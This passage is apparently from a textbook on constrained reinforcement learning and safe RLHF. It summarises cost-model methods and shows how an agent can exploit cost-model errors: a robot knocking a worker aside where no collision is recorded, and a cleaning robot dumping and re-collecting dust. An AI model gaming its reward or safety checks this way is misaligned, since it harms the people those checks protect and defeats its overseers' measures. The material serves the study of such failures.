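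Dai, Pan and colleagues separated safety from reward in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Annotators compared responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also judged whether each response was safe. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. Training then maximised expected reward under a limit on expected cost, using an adaptive multiplier to weight the cost. After three rounds starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%.

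The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score, which makes the problem with averages worse. If 90 responses have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero although one response in ten is seriously harmful. Extra caution on harmless questions can therefore offset harmful answers elsewhere.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method applies the constraint to each prompt, so a very safe answer to one question cannot offset a harmful answer to another. If negative costs count as zero, the average in the example becomes 0.8, which makes the violation visible.

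In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address uncertainty in the measured cost by training under a deliberately pessimistic limit, then running a Seldonian safety test, like the one for insulin doses, on separate data. In experiments on three language models with up to about three billion parameters, they report that their method usually produced safe models and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

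A better constraint or a stricter test still depends on the cost model. If annotators do not recognise dangerous chemistry in answers, the cost model may learn to rate such answers as safe, and the test will pass them with high confidence.

### When the cost or the reward is wrong

A mistake in the cost can make an unsafe policy look successful, whereas a mistake in the reward often shows up as poor performance. Suppose the warehouse robot records a collision only when something presses its front bumper. It could swerve and knock a worker out of the way with its side, still deliver on time, and earn an average return of 9 with a recorded cost of zero. Waiting earns only 8.991, so the solution to the constrained problem is to hit the worker, even with a budget of zero.

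In a tempting problem, the agent can earn more reward by exploiting such gaps. Suppose that a learned cost model wrongly rates an unsafe behaviour as safe 5% of the time, and that any of twenty unsafe behaviours could earn the agent more than safe behaviour. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent that maximises return within the learned constraint will tend to choose a behaviour that the model misses.

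Low and Kumar's cost model was about 95% accurate on recorded data before the agent started training. They kept collecting labels and updating the model, because a changing policy produces behaviour that the original data did not cover. The new labels can close gaps that labellers can see. Closing a gap like the one in the robot's bumper requires another source of information, such as injury reports from the workers.

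Filters have the same weakness, since they protect only against the failures their designer listed. Oh and colleagues point out that constrained methods that limit expected cost can still permit rare catastrophes. A perfect filter would allow none, if its designer had described the danger correctly and some policy could avoid it.

Even a perfect safety constraint does not correct other flaws in the reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for each gram of dust it collects. It can empty its bag onto the floor and collect the same dust again without hitting anyone, so a collision filter would allow it. The filter theorem guarantees the best safe return under the designer's reward, but here the policy that achieves that return leaves the floor dirty.
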